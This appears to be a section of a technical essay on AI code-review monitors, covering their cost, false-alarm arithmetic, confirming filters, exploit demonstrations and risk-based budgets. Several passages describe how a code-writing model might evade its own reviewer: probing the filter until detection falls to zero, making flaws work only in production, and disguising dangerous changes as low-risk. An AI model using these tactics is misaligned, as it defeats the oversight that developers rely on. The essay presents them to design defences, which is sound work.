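Agents that explore code freely can cost much more than reviewers with fixed contexts. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) tested ten general-purpose models on 26 deliberately vulnerable Python applications with 676 known vulnerabilities. At March 2026 prices, the scans cost from $8 to $136 per 100,000 lines, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $83 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the most expensive. The example codebase is close to 100,000 lines, assuming ten tokens a line, and Fable 5.2 could read it once in 19 fixed contexts for about $12.

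Agents often reread files and carry a growing history from step to step, which may explain part of the difference. The applications also average under 800 lines, so the fixed overhead of starting each scan makes up a larger share of the total than it would in a large project.

Kimi K2.5 found 45% of the vulnerabilities at $11 per 100,000 lines, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found only slightly more, 49%, at twelve times the price. Kolega.Dev, a specialised scanner sold by Pellew and Raza's employer at a list price of $25, found 81%, but 61% of its reports were false.

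None of the ten general-purpose models completed all 26 scans, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 19. If 12% of reviews fail and the system treats them as clean instead of rerunning them, a coverage floor of 25% drops to 22%.

### How much computing does a reviewer need?

Finding a mistake can take far less computing than writing the code. Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5.1-Codex different token budgets for reviewing code with known problems. It found a large share of the severe problems with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. Larger budgets mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms.

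The reviewer found a smaller share of the problems in code written by Codex than in human code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster as its reasoning budget shrank. Cutting the reviewer's reasoning is therefore riskier when the author is a model. The test also included only problems that an earlier reviewer had found and a person had confirmed, so it doesn't measure how much computing it takes to find flaws that earlier reviewers missed, which are the kind a malicious author would try to write.

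In everyday use, OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely by itself. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues track this gap for signs that the model has learned to evade its own checks, since the same model writes and reviews the code. They consider the reviewer similarly effective on both so far. But the measure counts only the reviewer's comments, so it would not reveal flaws that the reviewer misses.

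Searching for an unknown combination costs more than checking a particular suspicion. In Anthropic's example, an hour-long coding session with Claude Opus 5.5 costs 58 cents. An anchored sweep with the same model would cost $6.56, about 11 times as much, and reviewing five random groups would cost $1.64.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose each review of clean code has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm, independently of the others. The probability that 20 reviews of a clean change raise at least one is

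1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%

A full sweep of 380 contexts raises 7.6 on average, even if the codebase contains no flaws.

If one change in 1,000 is bad and the system catches 40% of the bad ones, then out of 10,000 changes it catches four bad ones and raises false alarms on about 3,320 clean ones. Only about one alarm in 830 is a true catch. Even if the reviewer caught every bad change, the figure would be about one in 330.

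In an anchored sweep, false alarms are unlikely to be independent, because the changed unit appears in all 20 contexts. If something odd but harmless in that unit triggers every review, the alarms will fall on far fewer than 33% of changes. The average is still 0.4 alarms per change, but the system can merge duplicates so that a person checks each oddity only once.

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study of alarms at the technology company Tencent, reports that checking one alarm by hand takes 10 to 20 minutes. At 15 minutes per alarm and $100 an hour, checking false alarms costs $10 per change. That is slightly less than the cost of an anchored sweep with the strong model and about 60 times the cost of one with the cheap model.

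Trębacz and colleagues use a formula to decide whether a comment is worth making:

expected benefit = P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × harm of a false alarm

In the example, about one alarm in 1,000 is real, and each alarm costs $25 to check. Even if false alarms did no other harm, investigating them all would pay only if catching a flaw saved more than about $25,000 on average. Catching a flaw in a payment system might save that much, but catching one in a help page probably wouldn't.

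People also stop using tools that waste their time. Trębacz and colleagues accepted a somewhat lower detection rate to reduce false alarms, because developers bypass a noisy reviewer. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the download tool curl permanently closed its bug bounty programme after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%; the corresponding share in the example is about 0.1%.

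High precision in a benchmark doesn't remove this problem. In RealVuln, 78.5% of Sonnet 4.6's reports were correct, but the applications had about one vulnerability for every 30 lines. The results imply roughly 337 true reports and 92 false ones. If the same code had only 1% as many vulnerabilities and the number of false reports stayed the same, only about 3.5% of reports would be correct.

### What a confirming review loses

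A system can use another model call to check whether each alarm reflects a real flaw, but any such filter risks dismissing real flaws too.

The best published results come from small test programs. In *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) tested models on alerts from static analysers, which look for bugs without running the code. They ran the model several times and checked whether its verdicts agreed. On one set of programs, they also had the model evaluate the reasoning behind each verdict before choosing one. The three models they highlight kept at least 98% of real bugs and dismissed at least 94.8% of false alarms on every set of programs.

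One of those sets was Juliet, a public collection of test cases. Klieber and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini could often identify which Juliet case it was seeing even after they had removed identifying details, so it may have remembered some answers from training. This is a reason for caution about the 97% accuracy that *VulnSAGE* (2026) reports on 100 Juliet alerts.

The Tencent study used 433 alarms from industrial code, of which 328 were false. The best method classified 93% to 94% of the alarms correctly, while dismissing every alarm would have been right 76% of the time. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the errors were dismissals of real bugs. The models did worse on alarms that required deeper reasoning across functions, so they may also do worse on cross-unit flaws.

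A more cautious design uses the model to gather evidence and a conventional program to make the decision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes EVIDENT, in which a language model writes code that reconstructs the conditions behind a warning, and a static analyser decides whether the warning is correct. On 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, EVIDENT classified 151 correctly, dismissing 111 false alarms and no confirmed bugs. Methods that let the model decide often dismissed more false alarms, but they also dismissed confirmed bugs with every model tested.

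The losses can be much larger. In *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to filter 91 findings from a scanner that attacks running websites. The filter removed 10 of the 21 false findings but also 16 of the 70 true ones, so precision rose only from 77% to 83%. All ten false findings it removed concerned SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, and it kept only 5 of the 18 true findings of that type.

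Judging related findings as a group worked less well than judging them separately. The best grouped result removed nine false findings but kept only 45 true ones, because one verdict applied to the whole group. A code reviewer should therefore judge every reported flaw separately, even when several come from the same context. The experiment had only 21 false findings, so the 95% confidence interval for the share that the main filter removed is wide, from 19% to 76%.

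A filter that discards some true findings lowers a code monitor's guaranteed chance of detection. If a coverage floor of 25% and a recognition rate of 60% give a 15% chance, a filter that keeps 54 of every 70 true findings reduces it to 11.6%. A code author who can test flaws on the filter could reduce it to zero. The system can prevent this by sending a random sample of dismissed alarms to a person. With an average of 0.4 alarms per change and a filter that dismisses 94.8% of false alarms, checking 5% of the dismissals takes less than five hours per 1,000 changes.

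### Running the flaw

A confirming model can repeat the first reviewer's mistake. In one case in *Refute-or-Promote*, more than 80 agents, including some told to disprove the claim, agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a flaw. One practical test showed that it did not. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that the report under review may itself bias the judge. Its verifier instead retraces the path from an attacker's input to the dangerous operation and, where possible, runs an attack in an isolated environment.

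Getting fresh responses from the site also helped in the website experiment. The model removed ten false findings using them, compared with seven using the scanner's saved responses.

A demonstration's reliability depends on the conditions in which it runs. When Klieber and colleagues had a model write programs to trigger suspected flaws, a validity check rejected every program aimed at a false alarm. But *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) found many false positives among more than 200 reported vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications, even though agents had run a demonstration of each one. Some of the attacks worked only in the test environment, where settings differed from those of the real site.

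An author could use the same difference to hide a flaw by making it work only on the real site, so a failed demonstration is weak evidence that the code is safe. The table shows the trade-off for 10,000 changes, ten of them bad. For the confirming review, it uses the rates that Klieber and colleagues report. The last row assumes, for illustration, that the system can demonstrate 60% of the remaining real flaws and wrongly accepts a demonstration for 2% of the remaining false alarms.

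| What the system requires | Clean changes with an alarm | Flaws caught | Share of alarmed changes that are true catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 3,321 | 4.0 | 1 in 830 |
| A report and a confirming review | 206 | 3.9 | 1 in 53 |
| A report, a confirming review and a demonstration | 4 | 2.4 | 1 in 3 |

Requiring a demonstration reduces the alarms to a manageable number but loses 40% of the flaws that the confirming review kept. For important code, it may be better to block a change immediately when a demonstration works and have a person review confirmed alarms that lack one.

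### When can the system stop?

A system can save money by ending the reviews of an alarm once the evidence is strong. Suppose one alarm in 1,000 is real, and each confirming review upholds 98% of real alarms and 5.2% of false ones, with independent errors. An alarm then has about a 2% chance of being real after one review upholds it, 26% after two and 87% after three.

If the system requires three agreeing reviews and stops at the first dismissal, it runs an average of only 1.05 reviews per false alarm, because the first review dismisses most of them. Requiring all three to agree keeps 94% of real flaws. These figures assume that the reviews make errors independently. The OpenSSL case shows that this assumption can fail badly, so at least one stage should use a different kind of evidence, such as a demonstration of the flaw.

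Stopping the sweep itself early saves much less. Once the system confirms a flaw, it can reject the change and skip the remaining contexts, but 999 changes in 1,000 are clean and need every planned review. Stopping because the first few contexts looked clean would lower the coverage floor. A sweep that ends after ten clean contexts out of 20 brings a given pair together only half the time.

### Budgets by risk and timing

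A system can spend more on reviewing changes that could do more harm and leave some reviews until after merging. Anthropic charges half price for work that can wait in a batch. OpenAI takes 30% off eligible requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% off those that can wait up to eight, which might suit a change that isn't urgent.

| Review | Contexts and model | Cost | Chance that a given pair appears together | Average false alarms |
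|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk change, before merging | 5 random groups, cheap model | $0.04 | 25% | 0.1 |
| High-risk change, before merging | All 20 groups and 5 searcher contexts, strong model | $17 | 100% | 0.5 |
| Whole codebase, after merging | Full sweep of 380, strong model at half price | $125 | 100% | 7.6 |

In the first two rows, the pair includes the changed unit. The searcher contexts are mainly for flaws that need three or more units. The false-alarm figures are based on an assumed rate of 2% for both models, though real rates will differ.

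An author might try to make a dangerous change look low-risk, so the system should base the risk level on what the code can do and ignore the author's description. Even then, part of a flaw may be in a file that seems harmless, so low-risk changes still need random reviews.

One sweep after merging covers many changes, which lowers the cost per change. At half price, it costs as much as 9.5 full-price anchored sweeps, so it is the cheaper way to cover every pair once a project merges ten or more changes between sweeps. But a flaw can do harm until the next sweep finds it. For code that moves money or controls access, a week's delay could cost far more than the $17 review.

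Suppose a project merges 180 low-risk changes and 20 high-risk ones each week. With one full sweep a week, the reviews cost about $473 and raise an average of 36 false alarms, which would take a person about nine hours to check. Confirming each alarm with the strong model adds about $25 and leaves about two for a person to check. Running an anchored sweep with the strong model on all 200 changes would cost $2,624 and raise 80 false alarms before confirmation.
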